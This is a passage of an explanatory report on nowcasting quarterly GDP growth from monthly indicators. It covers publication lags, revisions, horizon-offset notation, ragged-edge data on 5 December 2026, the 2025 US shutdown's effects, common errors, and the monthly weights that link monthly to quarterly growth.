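# Nowcasting quarterly economic figures from monthly data: methods, the choice of forecast date and accuracy

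## What a nowcast is and why it is needed

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the current period, or for one that has just ended, made before the official number comes out. Economists took the word, a blend of "now" and "forecast", from meteorology. Weather forecasters can observe today's weather, but economists have to estimate the present and even the recent past, because nobody can measure the size of an economy until statisticians have collected and added up returns from firms, shops and tax offices. The figure is usually the quarterly growth of real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of the final goods and services that a country produces, and forecasters estimate it mostly from monthly data.

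On 25 November 2026, with more than a month of the quarter left, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* estimated annualised growth of 2.9% for October to December. *GDPNow* is a statistical model whose estimates the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official accounts, is due to publish its first figure for the quarter on 28 January 2027, nine weeks after that nowcast, according to its *Release Schedule*. By 1 December the Atlanta Fed had raised its estimate to 3.1%. EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026) lists earlier values, including the initial 3.2% on 29 October and a peak of 3.7% on 2 November. The Atlanta Fed makes no judgemental adjustments and does not allow changes to the model's code during a quarter, so these movements should come from new data alone.

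### The basic terms

A nowcast estimates a figure, called the target, for a particular quarter, called the reference quarter. Here the target is real GDP growth and the reference quarter is 2026:Q4. An indicator is a series that comes out more often than the target, usually monthly, and helps to estimate it. Hard data are indicators that measure activity, such as output, sales and trade. Soft data are survey answers about activity, such as the share of purchasing managers who report more new orders than a month earlier. Soft data tend to come out sooner, but hard data are closer to what statisticians add up to get GDP. Much of the research on nowcasting concerns how to weigh these advantages against each other.

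The publication lag is the time between the end of a period and the release of its data. Lags differ between indicators, so on any given day some series run to a later month than others. Forecasters call this uneven end of the dataset a ragged edge. For example, BEA is scheduled to publish income and consumer spending for January 2027 on 25 February, but trade for January not until 9 March. A forecaster estimating first-quarter growth on 2 March will have consumer spending for January, business surveys for January and February, and no trade data for the quarter.

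A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. Statisticians also call each successive official estimate of a single quarter a vintage.

The forecast origin, the date on which someone makes an estimate, determines what data the estimate can use and whether it is a forecast, a nowcast or a backcast. An estimate for 2026:Q4 made in September 2026 or earlier is a forecast, because the quarter has not begun. One made in October, November or December is a nowcast in the strict sense. One made from 1 January 2027 until the official release on the 28th is a backcast, because the quarter is over but its figure is not out. Everyday usage is looser. The Atlanta Fed calls all its estimates for a quarter nowcasts, and normally starts them just after BEA publishes its first figure for the previous quarter. Its estimates for the first quarter of 2018 ran from 29 January to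 26 April, so nearly four weeks of them were backcasts in the strict sense.

American growth figures need some translation. According to BEA's *Quick Guide* (2020), quarterly data are annualised unless a table specifies otherwise. Annualised growth is the growth that a full year would bring if the economy kept up the quarter's pace for four quarters:

annualised growth = 100 × [(GDP this quarter ÷ GDP last quarter)⁴ − 1]

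BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives the same growth as 3.4% at an annual rate and 0.8% at a quarterly rate. European offices lead with the quarterly rate. *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), a release of 7 December from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, puts US growth in the third quarter at 1.1%, when BEA's headline for that quarter was 4.3%. The two figures agree, since the first is a quarterly rate and the second an annualised one. Errors scale in the same way, so a miss of one percentage point in the annualised rate is a miss of about a quarter of a point in the quarterly rate, and anyone comparing an American accuracy study with a European one has to convert first.

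Studies of nowcasting often use two averages of the size of errors. Suppose a nowcaster's growth estimates for four quarters are off by 0.5, −0.5, 1.0 and −2.0 percentage points.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and takes the average: (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.0) ÷ 4 = 1.0.
- Root-mean-squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the root: √[(0.25 + 0.25 + 1.0 + 4.0) ÷ 4] = √1.375 ≈ 1.17.

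Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. RMSE is therefore never smaller than MAE, and one extraordinary quarter, such as the spring of 2020, can dominate the RMSE.

### Why the official figure comes late

GDP figures are published late because their source data arrive late. BEA (2026), in *The Reliability of BEA Statistics*, notes that the most comprehensive sources, including tax records, can take months or even years to become available, and that relying on the Economic Census alone would allow a GDP figure only once every five years. The agency therefore publishes early estimates based on incomplete data and revises them on a fixed schedule. The advance estimate comes about 30 days after the quarter ends, the second estimate at about 60 days and the third at about 90. For 2026:Q4, the dates are 28 January, 25 February and 31 March 2027.

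In *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) describe the earliest GDP estimates as based on partial and preliminary data, with trend projections where there are no data. For example, the full trade report for December 2026 is due on 4 February 2027, a week after the advance estimate for the fourth quarter.

Europe made the same trade-off between speed and complete data more recently. Eurostat used to publish its first GDP figure about 45 days after the quarter ended. Statistics Finland's *Preliminary GDP flash estimate in 30 days for Europe* (2016) announced an additional estimate at about 30 days, starting on 29 April 2016. National offices made this possible by sending in their own estimates two weeks earlier, but to do so they often had to estimate the third month of the quarter, at least in part. The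 first official figure is therefore to some extent a nowcast too, on both sides of the Atlantic.

Publication lags for the third quarter of 2026 differed between economies. The American GDP figure came out on 29 October. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) followed a day later, using data from 19 member states and giving the dates of three further rounds. The UK's Office for National Statistics took longer and published its first estimate on 12 November, as Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *UK Statistics Office Publishes July-September GDP Component Time Series* (2026) gives 22 December for the next release. The annualised rates for the euro area and the UK in the table were converted with the formula above.

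| | First figure for 2026:Q3 | Days after the quarter | Later rounds (days after the quarter) | First growth figure, quarterly | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 October | 29 | 25 November (56), third estimate (about 90) | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Euro area | 30 October | 30 | 13 November (44), 7 December (68), 19 January 2027 (111) | 0.4% | about 1.6% |
| United Kingdom | 12 November | 43 | 22 December (83) | 0.7% | about 2.8% |

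A nowcast for the UK thus has about two weeks longer to be useful than one for the US or the euro area.

Publication lags can change, however. After the US government shutdown of 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled the advance estimate for that year's third quarter and scheduled an initial estimate for 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended, with a single update on 22 January. It also postponed the first estimate for the fourth quarter because the source data would not be ready in time. Reconstructing what a forecaster could have known at a past date requires the actual release dates, because typical lags would be wrong for such quarters.

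### Why it then changes

Each later round replaces projections and preliminary returns with fuller data, and the revisions can be large. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because of upward revisions to investment and consumer spending. Revisions can also reverse earlier ones. On 30 April, BEA (2026) estimated growth for the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%. The second estimate was 1.6%, and BEA (2026) raised it to 2.1% in the third.

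BEA continues to revise these current estimates after 90 days. Its annual updates bring in new source data for at least the previous five years and sometimes introduce new methods. Its comprehensive updates, about every five years, can change both the data and the definitions behind GDP.

From 2000 to 2024, the average change between the advance and third estimates was 0.52 percentage points, annualised, and BEA finds that such changes have more than halved since 2010–2014. Fixler and colleagues compared each early estimate for 1999–2022 with the latest available one. For real growth, the mean absolute revision, which is the MAE of an official estimate, was 1.21 points for the advance estimate, 1.18 for the second and 1.19 for the third. Two more months of source data therefore brought the estimate hardly any closer to the latest figure. The period includes the pandemic, which inflates all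 three numbers. Revisions to the advance estimate averaged zero, so it was not biased, and for growth in current dollars it had the same sign as the latest estimate 97% of the time.

The same study gives a 90% range of −0.87 to +1.07 points for the revision from the advance to the second estimate. The 0.9-point rise of November 2026 falls inside that range, near the top.

A headline growth figure can stay the same while related figures are revised. Between 30 October and 7 December 2026, Eurostat's figure for euro-area growth in the third quarter stayed at 0.4%, while Ireland's went from 5.5% to 5.9%, Germany's from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the euro area's second-quarter growth from 0.6% to 0.7%. A revision of 0.1 percentage points to quarterly growth is about 0.4 points at the annualised rate used in the United States.

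### Where the methods came from

The economist Lawrence Klein and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania developed the first systematic approach in the late 1980s and the 1990s. They used bridge equations, which are quarterly regressions of GDP, or one of its components, on monthly indicators. The forecaster first fills in any missing months with forecasts. In 1996 Preston Miller and Daniel Chin of the Minneapolis Fed showed how to use monthly data to improve a quarterly model's forecasts, and the Atlanta Fed credits their study as a source for the bridge equations in GDPNow. Meanwhile, central banks were doing much of this work by hand. The economists Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright observed in 2009 that the Federal Reserve Board's staff could predict BEA's coming announcement fairly precisely by copying the main steps of BEA's calculation.

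The formal framework dates from 2008, when Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small published *Nowcasting: The real-time informational content of macroeconomic data*. They modelled the ragged edge of the data rather than trimming it away, and summarised many monthly series with a few common factors. Their method produces a new estimate after every release, so it can also measure how much each release contributed. The method suited central banks, which have to set interest rates between GDP announcements. Within two years researchers had built related models for the euro area and New Zealand. The Atlanta Fed's model went live in 2014, and the New York Fed publishes a nowcast from a dynamic factor model descended from the 2008 approach.

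### What a nowcaster has to decide

The first choice is when to make the estimate. An estimate for 2026:Q4 made on 29 October uses much less data than one made in late January, so comparing two methods is of little use unless both are applied at the same date. Calendar dates are awkward for such comparisons because publication lags differ between countries and occasionally change. One alternative is to use the horizon offset, which is the number of months of the reference quarter that the indicators already cover.

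Forecasters must also deal with incomplete quarters. If retail sales are available for October but not for November and December, a forecaster can predict the two missing months and treat the quarter as complete, relate GDP growth directly to the October figure, or estimate the general state of the economy from every available series and derive GDP growth from that estimate. These methods can give different results from the same data.

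A nowcast's accuracy is hard to judge because the official figure it is compared with gets revised. According to EconoTimes, GDPNow's final estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.3%, which differed from the advance estimate by 0.1 percentage points and from the second estimate, four weeks later, by 1.0.

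## Choosing the date within the quarter: the horizon offset

The horizon offset k counts the months of the reference quarter that the indicators already cover. For 2026:Q4, k is 0 if the data stop in September or earlier, 1 if they run to October, 2 if they run to November and 3 if they run to December. The fractional horizon h is the share of the quarter that is still missing:

h = 1 − k/3

As each month's data come in, h falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3 and finally to 0. "Horizon offset" is a convenient name, not a standard term. Researchers and software makers use several other notations for it, and the same fraction can stand for different amounts of data in different papers.

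### Notation

Clements and Galvão (2006), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data*, used fractional horizons to forecast US growth and inflation from monthly indicators. In their notation, an estimate from data that stop at the end of the previous quarter has a horizon of one quarter, or h = 1. The horizon falls to 2/3 when the first month's figure is available and to 1/3 when the second is. They did not use h = 0, but they included horizons longer than a quarter. For example, a forecast of second-quarter growth from data to February has h = 4/3, because March is missing as well as the whole second quarter. The offset k cannot express these longer horizons, since it is 0 whenever the data stop before the quarter begins.

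Their timetable for growth in 2000:Q1 links the notation to the calendar. The indicators were industrial production, employment and capacity utilisation.

| h | k | Latest indicator month | Vintage | Past data for estimating the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | December 1999 | January 2000 | GDP to 1999:Q4, indicator to September 1999 |
| 2/3 | 1 | January 2000 | February 2000 | GDP to 1999:Q4, indicator to October 1999 |
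| 1/3 | 2 | February 2000 | March 2000 | GDP to 1999:Q4, indicator to November 1999 |

The January figures come from the February vintage because statisticians had not yet published them in January. An estimate with h = 2/3 is therefore made in February, and half the quarter is over by the middle of that month.

The last column concerns how the model is estimated. For a nowcast with one month of data, Clements and Galvão paired growth in 1999:Q4 with indicator data up to October 1999, growth in 1999:Q3 with data up to July, and so on back through the sample. The data for each past quarter stop at the same point as the data for the current one, and the coefficients differ from one horizon to the next. The coefficients can also change because a new vintage revises the indicator's whole history.

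The timetable assumes that GDP data were available slightly earlier than they were. All three rows use GDP up to 1999:Q4, but BEA publishes its first figure about 30 days after a quarter ends, so a forecaster in mid-January 2000 did not yet have the fourth-quarter figure. The estimate with h = 1 was possible only at the very end of January.

Andreou, Ghysels and Kourtellos (2010), in *Should macroeconomic forecasters use daily financial data and how?*, counted the months of data available within the reference quarter instead of the months missing. They called these data "leads", because a traditional forecast uses only data up to the end of the previous quarter. On the last day of February, a forecaster has two months of leads, or about 44 trading days of financial prices. Leads in this sense are unrelated to leading indicators, which are series that tend to turn before the economy does.

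Daily prices have no publication lag and are not revised later, so the offset matches the calendar, and k = 2 two months into the quarter. With monthly statistics, k is often 1 or less at that point. Andreou and colleagues relied on market prices to reflect economic news as it came out, so they did not have to track the release calendar.

More recent papers often number their nowcasts 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024) make an estimate at the end of each month of the quarter, and their h refers to the date of the estimate, not the latest data used. For example, their February nowcast for 2023:Q1 has h = 1/3, although a typical indicator runs only to January because of publication delays. Clements and Galvão would give that nowcast h = 2/3. Comparing the two papers therefore requires adding 1/3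 to the h of Hauzenberger and colleagues. Otherwise, the errors at h = 1/3 come from two months of data in Clements and Galvão's paper but only one month in Hauzenberger and colleagues'.

In software, the user usually specifies the cut-off as a lag. EViews' *Nowcasting GDP with PMI using MIDAS-GETS* (2020), a tutorial for a statistics program, estimates euro-area growth from the purchasing managers' index (PMI), a monthly business survey. By default, the program uses data up to the third month of the quarter. A lag of one month moves the cut-off to the second month, and a lag of three months moves it to the end of the previous quarter, so k is 3 minus the lag. The tutorial's example is set at the start of March 2019, when the February survey is already available, so the lag is 1.

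| k | h in Clements and Galvão | Leads in Andreou and colleagues | h in Hauzenberger and colleagues, typical indicator | Lag in EViews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 2/3 | 3 months |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 month (about 22 trading days) | 1/3 | 2 months |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 months (about 44 trading days) | 0 | 1 month |
| 3 | 0 (not in the paper) | not in the paper | not in the paper | none (the default) |

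### Three distances

The notation is confusing partly because three similar-sounding quantities are easily mixed up. The first is the amount of data available, which k measures. The second is the number of days until the quarter ends, which determines whether an estimate is a nowcast or a backcast. The third is the number of days until the official release, after which the nowcast is no longer useful.

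On 5 December 2026 the fourth quarter had 26 days to run, and BEA's first figure, due on 28 January 2027, was 54 days away. A forecaster can't tell from either number how many months of retail sales are available. Both counts fall by one every day, while k stays the same for weeks and then jumps when a report comes out.

The term "one-month-ahead nowcast" is therefore ambiguous. For 2026:Q4 it could mean an estimate made on 1 December, 30 days before the quarter ends, or on 29 December, 30 days before the release. It could also mean an estimate made with one month of the quarter's data missing, which is possible from 1 December for a business survey but only from 16 December for retail sales.

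### The ragged edge on 5 December 2026

The Atlanta Fed publishes a calendar of the releases that enter GDPNow. A version from April 2026 already listed the November and December dates, and later reports confirm those relevant here.

The newest figure on 5 December came from the Institute for Supply Management (ISM) manufacturing survey. Its headline index for November was 55.4%, as Smith (2026) reported on 1 December in *November ISM Report*. The latest retail sales and personal income figures were for October. Retail sales rose 0.2%, according to ABC News' *Shoppers slowed spending in October with high prices leading to caution* (2026), published on 17 November, and personal income rose 0.7%, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

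Trade data were even further behind. The St. Louis Fed's *Trade Balance* (2026), which combines goods and services, ended in September. IndustryWeek's *US Trade Deficit Contracts Slightly in September* (2026) covered the September figures on 4 November, and the next report was due on 8 December.

| Indicator | Latest month on 5 December | Release date | k | h | Next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
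| ISM manufacturing survey | November | 1 December | 2 | 1/3 | early January |
| Retail sales | October | 17 November | 1 | 2/3 | 16 December |
| Personal income and outlays | October | 25 November | 1 | 2/3 | 23 December |
| Trade in goods and services | September | 4 November | 0 | 1 | 8 December |

One forecast origin thus has three different offsets, so describing the whole dataset as "two months in" would be misleading. A forecaster who wants a single k could cut every series back to the last month that all of them cover. On 5 December that would mean k = 0 and would discard two months of survey answers and a month of consumer spending. It is better to record the origin and the latest month available for each indicator.

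The offsets also change quickly, so "a December nowcast" could refer to more than one set of them. After the trade report on 8 December, the offsets for the survey, retail sales and trade would be 2, 1 and 1. After the retail report on 16 December, they would be 2, 2 and 1.

The term "trade data" needs defining because the Census Bureau publishes advance figures for goods alone before its full report on goods and services. EconoTimes' *U.S. Goods Trade Deficit Widens to $134.9 Billion in September* (2026) reported the September goods figure on 28 October, a week before the full report. Between the two releases, the goods data cover one more month than the data for total trade.

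### Ways to choose forecast origins

Some forecasters choose the forecast date to fit the decision that the nowcast has to inform. Clements and Galvão give the example of the Federal Reserve Board's staff, who prepare forecasts several times a quarter for meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Testing a model at past meeting dates shows a central bank how useful the model would have been for those decisions. However, the timing of meetings relative to data releases varies. One meeting may fall the day after a retail sales report, and the equivalent meeting a quarter later may fall the day before the report, so an average error for "the second meeting of the quarter" can mix nowcasts with different offsets.

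Hauzenberger and colleagues nowcast at month ends, which is simpler. They get three nowcasts in every quarter, and the offset for each is nearly the same from quarter to quarter, so errors are easy to pool over 30 years. But important surveys come out just after the month ends. On 30 November 2026, the latest ISM survey covered October, and the November survey came out the next day. A forecaster who nowcasts only at month ends can't use the November survey until 31 December.

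A third possibility is a fixed number of days from the start of the quarter. Assunção and Fernandes (2022), in *Nowcasting the Portuguese GDP with Monthly Data*, made estimates at days 0, 30, 60, 90 and 100, the last of them ten days into the following quarter and so a backcast. They also set out how many months of each indicator a forecaster has on each day. In terms of k, some of their series look like this:

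| Portuguese indicator | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sentiment survey | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cement sales, car sales | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Industrial production | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exports of goods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Exports of goods and services | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On day 60, forecasters have two months of a survey, one month of hard data on activity and no trade data. The American data had the same pattern on 5 December, about 65 days into the quarter, which suggests that a ragged edge of this shape is ordinary and not specific to one country's release calendar.

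Every entry in the column for day 0 is 0, even though the sentiment survey ran to the last month of the previous quarter, industrial production to its second month and exports only to its first. So at early origins, the latest available month of each series is more informative than k.

Weekly updates suit an institution that wants to publish on a regular day. They give about 13 estimates during a quarter and a few more before the official figure. Some weeks bring several reports and others almost none, so neighbouring estimates share most of their data and errors, and the 13 errors in a quarter are far from independent tests. A model built on daily financial prices, like that of Andreou and colleagues, can produce an estimate on any day and needs a fixed schedule less.

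The last option is to update after each major release. The Atlanta Fed does this six or seven times a month, with at least one update after each of seven reports, including the ISM survey, retail sales and the full trade report. Some other data, such as existing-home sales, are added on the next update day. EconoTimes counted eight updates for 2026:Q4 between 29 October and 1 December. This schedule brings important figures into the estimate soon after their release, and each change in the estimate has only a few possible causes. However, the dates are irregular, so comparing the tenth update of one quarter with the tenth of another makes little sense.

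For comparing methods, month ends or fixed days are the safer choice, because the offsets are mostly the same from quarter to quarter. For a live nowcast, updating after each release has little downside if the forecaster saves every estimate with its date, because anyone can later pick out the estimate that was current on day 60 or on the eve of a policy meeting. Readers can do this with the Atlanta Fed's archive, which goes back to 2011. A forecaster who has saved only month-end estimates cannot recover the ones in between.

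### How long to wait

A later origin generally means more data and smaller errors, but it leaves less time to act on the estimate. The value of waiting depends on the indicator. In Clements and Galvão's real-time test, moving from h = 1 to h = 1/3, which added two months of data, cut the RMSE by 19% with industrial production as the indicator but by only 1% with employment.

In the Portuguese study, errors shrank from day 0 to day 100, most clearly between days 30 and 60. The new monthly data probably do not explain all of that gain. Until 2020 Portugal published GDP about 45 days after the quarter ended, so the previous quarter's growth figure also arrived between days 30 and 60. The offset k counts only indicator months, so a forecaster should record separately whether the previous quarter's GDP is out.

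The last ten days in that study illustrate the trade-off. Between days 90 and 100, another month of data became available for cement sales, car sales and exports of goods. The first GDP figure came out 45 days after the quarter ended, so an estimate made on day 100 was still about 35 days ahead of it. In the United States, an estimate made on day 100 would be less than three weeks ahead. The case for a backcast is therefore stronger where the statistical office publishes GDP later.

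Sometimes the date of a decision determines when the forecast must be made. A committee that meets on 9 December cannot use November's retail sales, which are due a week later. Waiting for more data also does not remove all error, and the Atlanta Fed warns that GDPNow can still miss by a substantial amount just before the official release.

### The 2025 shutdown

All these rules assume that official figures are published on schedule. The US government shutdown of 2025 delayed BEA's first figure for the third quarter until 23 December. GDPNow's first nowcast for the fourth quarter required that figure, so the Atlanta Fed's calendar lists it for the same day, eight days before the quarter ended. Normally the first nowcast comes about 90 days before the official release and some two months before the quarter ends.

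| Reference quarter | First nowcast | Last nowcast | Days between them | Scheduled updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025:Q4 | 23 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 58 | 13 |
| 2026:Q1 | 20 February 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 68 | 15 |
| 2026:Q2 | 30 April 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 89 | 20 |
| 2026:Q3 | 30 July 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 90 | 21 |

The disruption therefore lasted into a second quarter. It also changed the shape of the ragged edge, because official data fell behind while the ISM survey, which does not depend on the government, kept to its usual dates. Retail sales reports came out on 14 January, 10 February, 6 March, 1 April, 21 April and 14 May. The May report was back in the usual mid-month slot, so it presumably covered April. If each report covered one month, the 14 January report covered November. A forecaster who applied the normal lag in mid-January would have assumed that retail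 sales were complete for the quarter (k = 3), when December was still missing.

By the same count, the trade report of 19 February covered December, so the delay gave the last nowcast for 2025:Q4 a full quarter of trade data. The trade report for a quarter's last month normally comes out after the first GDP figure.

Anyone averaging GDPNow's errors by position in the sequence of nowcasts should therefore treat 2025:Q4 separately. The first nowcast for that quarter had survey data for two of its months, while the first for 2026:Q4, on 29 October, had none. Sorting the estimates by the latest month available for each indicator avoids most of the problem.

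### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is being out by one month. It can come from mixing the two meanings of h, reading a lag in the wrong direction, or treating the month a figure describes as the month it was published. In a small example from the EViews tutorial, the worked case is set at the start of March 2019 and the later series of tests starts "in February 2018", but both use survey data up to February. A typical symptom is a set of forecast errors that resembles another study's results at the neighbouring offset. Another is a program that runs on past quarters but fails on the current one, because the default lag needs data for a third month that do not exist yet.

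A more damaging mistake is using data before their publication. A test with a forecast origin of 5 December makes this mistake if it includes October's trade figures, which came out three days later. One symptom is forecast errors that are very small in testing but larger in live use. Another is errors that do not shrink on the day an important report comes out, because the report's data were already in the model. A simple safeguard is to store a release date with every figure and reject any figure released after the forecast origin. This does not deal with revisions, which require vintages as well.

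Assuming the wrong publication lag causes the same problem less obviously. EViews puts the release of euro-area GDP at about three months after the quarter ends. But the regression in its March 2019 example uses growth for 2018:Q4, which would not have been available yet with that lag. The example works only because Eurostat publishes its first estimate after about 30 days. Assuming too long a lag excludes usable data, while too short a lag lets the model use figures that had not been published by the forecast date.

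The remaining mistake is to estimate one set of coefficients and apply it at every offset. Suppose quarterly growth moves one for one with the average of three monthly figures, the months are unrelated, and January's figure is 0.9 points above normal. With nothing known about February and March, the best forecast of the quarter's average is 0.3 points above normal, since January is a third of the quarter. A forecaster who applies the coefficient from complete quarters to January alone gets 0.9, which is three times too much. If strong months tend to follow strong months, the best forecast lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the coefficient from complete quarters is still too large.

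If a model uses the same coefficients at every horizon, its nowcast can swing widely early in the quarter and then move back towards the average as more months arrive. Clements and Galvão avoid this by estimating the model separately at each horizon, as is usual with MIDAS regressions. Bridge equations can keep a single set of coefficients because the forecaster fills in the missing months first.

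## How much each month contributes to quarterly growth

Growth in the first month of a quarter contributes most to quarterly growth, although the offset k counts all months equally. If output rises in October and stays at the new level, it is higher in all three months of the fourth quarter, while a rise in December affects only one. Growth in August and September also matters because it determines how far above the third-quarter average output starts the fourth quarter.

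### Deriving the weights

Suppose statisticians could measure GDP every month. Fourth-quarter growth then compares average GDP in October to December with average GDP in July to September. Let g stand for a month's growth over the month before. Four steps lead from monthly to quarterly growth:

1. Write quarterly growth as a difference in logarithms, ln(average of October to December) − ln(average of July to September). For small changes this is almost the same as the percentage change.
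2. Replace the logarithm of each average with the average of the three logarithms, and pair each month with the one three months earlier. This gives ⅓ × [(ln Oct − ln Jul) + (ln Nov − ln Aug) + (ln Dec − ln Sep)].
3. Split each difference into monthly growth rates. The first is g(Aug) + g(Sep) + g(Oct), the second is g(Sep) + g(Oct) + g(Nov), and the third is g(Oct) + g(Nov) + g(Dec).
4. Add them up. August and December appear once, September and November twice, and October three times.

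quarterly growth ≈ ⅓ g(Aug) + ⅔ g(Sep) + g(Oct) + ⅔ g(Nov) + ⅓ g(Dec)

The weights add up to 3, so steady monthly growth of 0.2% gives quarterly growth of 0.6%. July's growth has no effect on quarterly growth because it raises the level of both quarters equally.

Mariano and Murasawa (2003) introduced the approximation in *A new coincident index of business cycles* to combine quarterly GDP with monthly indicators in a single model. The key step is the second, which treats quarterly GDP as the geometric rather than the arithmetic mean of three monthly values. Researchers still use the approximation. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025), for example, imposes the same five weights so that monthly growth estimates fit the official quarterly figure.

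Some papers scale the weights differently. *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior* (Ankargren, Unosson and Yang, 2019) multiplies monthly growth by three to put it on the same scale as quarterly growth, so the weights become 1/9, 2/9, 1/3, 2/9 and 1/9, which add up to 1.

In normal times the approximation introduces almost no error. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022), which applies the same idea to annual growth, notes that the errors from using logarithms and from using the geometric mean partly offset each other. But the approximation can fail when output changes sharply from month to month. If GDP is flat until October, falls by 20% in November and returns to its old level in December, monthly growth is −20% and then +25%. The formula gives quarterly growth of −5.0%, while the true figure is −6.7%. For a quarter like spring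 2020, it is safer to estimate the monthly levels and average them.

### A worked example

In this example, monthly growth is 0.2% in August, 0.1% in September and 0.5% in October. The figures for November and December are still missing, so the forecaster sets both at the average rate, 0.2%.

⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × 0.1 + 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2 ≈ 0.83%

Calculating growth from the levels gives 0.835%, so the approximation is off by about 0.002 percentage points. Before October's figure came out, the forecaster would have used 0.2% for that month too, and the estimate would have been 0.53%. The October surprise raises the nowcast by the full 0.3 points because that month has a weight of 1. At an annualised rate, the estimate rises from about 2.2% to 3.4%. The same surprise would have added 0.2 points to quarterly growth in November and 0.1 in December.

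British data provide a rough check on the smallest weight. Car production fell by 28.6% in September 2025, when a cyber incident stopped work at a major manufacturer. According to the ONS, the UK's statistical office, this took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth. Because September is the third month of its quarter, the formula implies a loss of about 0.06 points for the quarter. The ONS puts the industry's contribution over the three months at −0.06 points.

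September's growth also has a weight of ⅔ in fourth-quarter growth, so the stoppage would take a further 0.11 points off that quarter's growth unless production recovered. Each month's growth has a total weight of 1 across its own quarter and the next. The weight in its own quarter is 1 for the first month, ⅔ for the second and ⅓ for the third.

### Carry-over

Carry-over is the part of a quarter's growth that earlier months have determined. It equals the growth the quarter would show if GDP stayed at its level in the last month of the previous quarter. For the fourth quarter this is ⅓ g(Aug) + ⅔ g(Sep), or about 0.13% in the worked example.

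Carry-over from the previous quarter can make a quarter grow even when none of its months do. In the ONS's first estimates for the third quarter of 2025, GDP fell 0.1% in July, was flat in August and fell another 0.1% in September, yet rose 0.1% over the quarter. Weighted by 1, ⅔ and ⅓, the three monthly changes subtracted about 0.13 points from quarterly growth, so carry-over from May and June must have added roughly 0.2 points, allowing for rounding.

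The euro area has no official monthly GDP series, so Forsells and Gareis (2022), in *Carry-over effects and intra-quarter GDP growth*, estimated one for the European Central Bank. They used data on industrial, construction and services production to divide quarterly GDP among the months. In their estimates, carry-over and growth within the quarter each contributed 0.4 percentage points to the 0.8% growth in the second quarter of 2022. In the third quarter, carry-over contributed 0.3 points, but GDP grew by only 0.2% because activity within the quarter subtracted 0.1 points.

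As that case shows, quarterly growth can be lower than the carry-over, although Tödter (2010), in *How useful is the carry-over effect for short-term economic forecasting?*, found that people sometimes read the carry-over as a minimum. The carry-over is also usually not the best forecast, because it assumes no growth in the coming months. In the worked example, adding two months' worth of average growth (weights 1 + ⅔ + ⅓ = 2) raises the estimate from 0.13% to 0.53%.

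### A benchmark for each offset

The weights also imply how much a forecaster could know at each offset under ideal conditions. This report's benchmark calculation assumes that statisticians observe the target itself every month without error, and that monthly growth is equally variable and independent across months. The forecaster fills in missing months with the average growth rate.

If monthly growth rates are independent, each month contributes to the variance of quarterly growth in proportion to its squared weight. The squares are 1/9, 4/9, 1, 4/9 and 1/9, which add up to 19/9. October therefore accounts for 9/19 of the variance, September and November for 4/19 each, and August and December for 1/19 each.

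| Latest month known | k | Share of variance known | Standard deviation of the error (nothing known = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| August | 0 | 1/19 (5%) | 0.97 |
| September | 0 | 5/19 (26%) | 0.86 |
| October | 1 | 14/19 (74%) | 0.51 |
| November | 2 | 18/19 (95%) | 0.23 |
| December | 3 | 19/19 (100%) | 0 |

The usual benchmark for k = 0 is the September row, which uses complete data for the previous quarter. At early forecast dates, some series end a month or two before that quarter does. The two rows above September show the effect of these missing months, which k does not count.

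October's figure reduces the variance of the error nine times as much as December's. The standard deviation, which corresponds to the RMSE, falls more evenly, by 0.35 with October's figure, 0.28 with November's and 0.23 with December's. Once the first month's figure is known, the variance has fallen by three-quarters, but the typical error is still half its starting size.

On 5 December 2026, consumer spending data ran to October and trade data to September. By the benchmark, the available data account for 74% of the variance in the quarter's spending growth and 26% of the variance in its trade growth. By this measure, it was worth waiting for the trade report of 8 December. December's trade report, due in February, would add only about 5% of the variance in trade growth.

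Nowcasts can show the same pattern when the model includes the weights. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, apply the formula to consumption and trade in a model for the New York Fed. On average over 2006–2024, consumption surprises moved the model's GDP estimate most when they were for the first month of the quarter. In the bank's existing factor model, which does not apply the formula to these components, surprises had similar effects whichever month they were for. In early 2025, January's consumption figure lowered the new model's estimate of annualised first-quarter growth by 1.84 percentage points.

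### Why real nowcasts improve less

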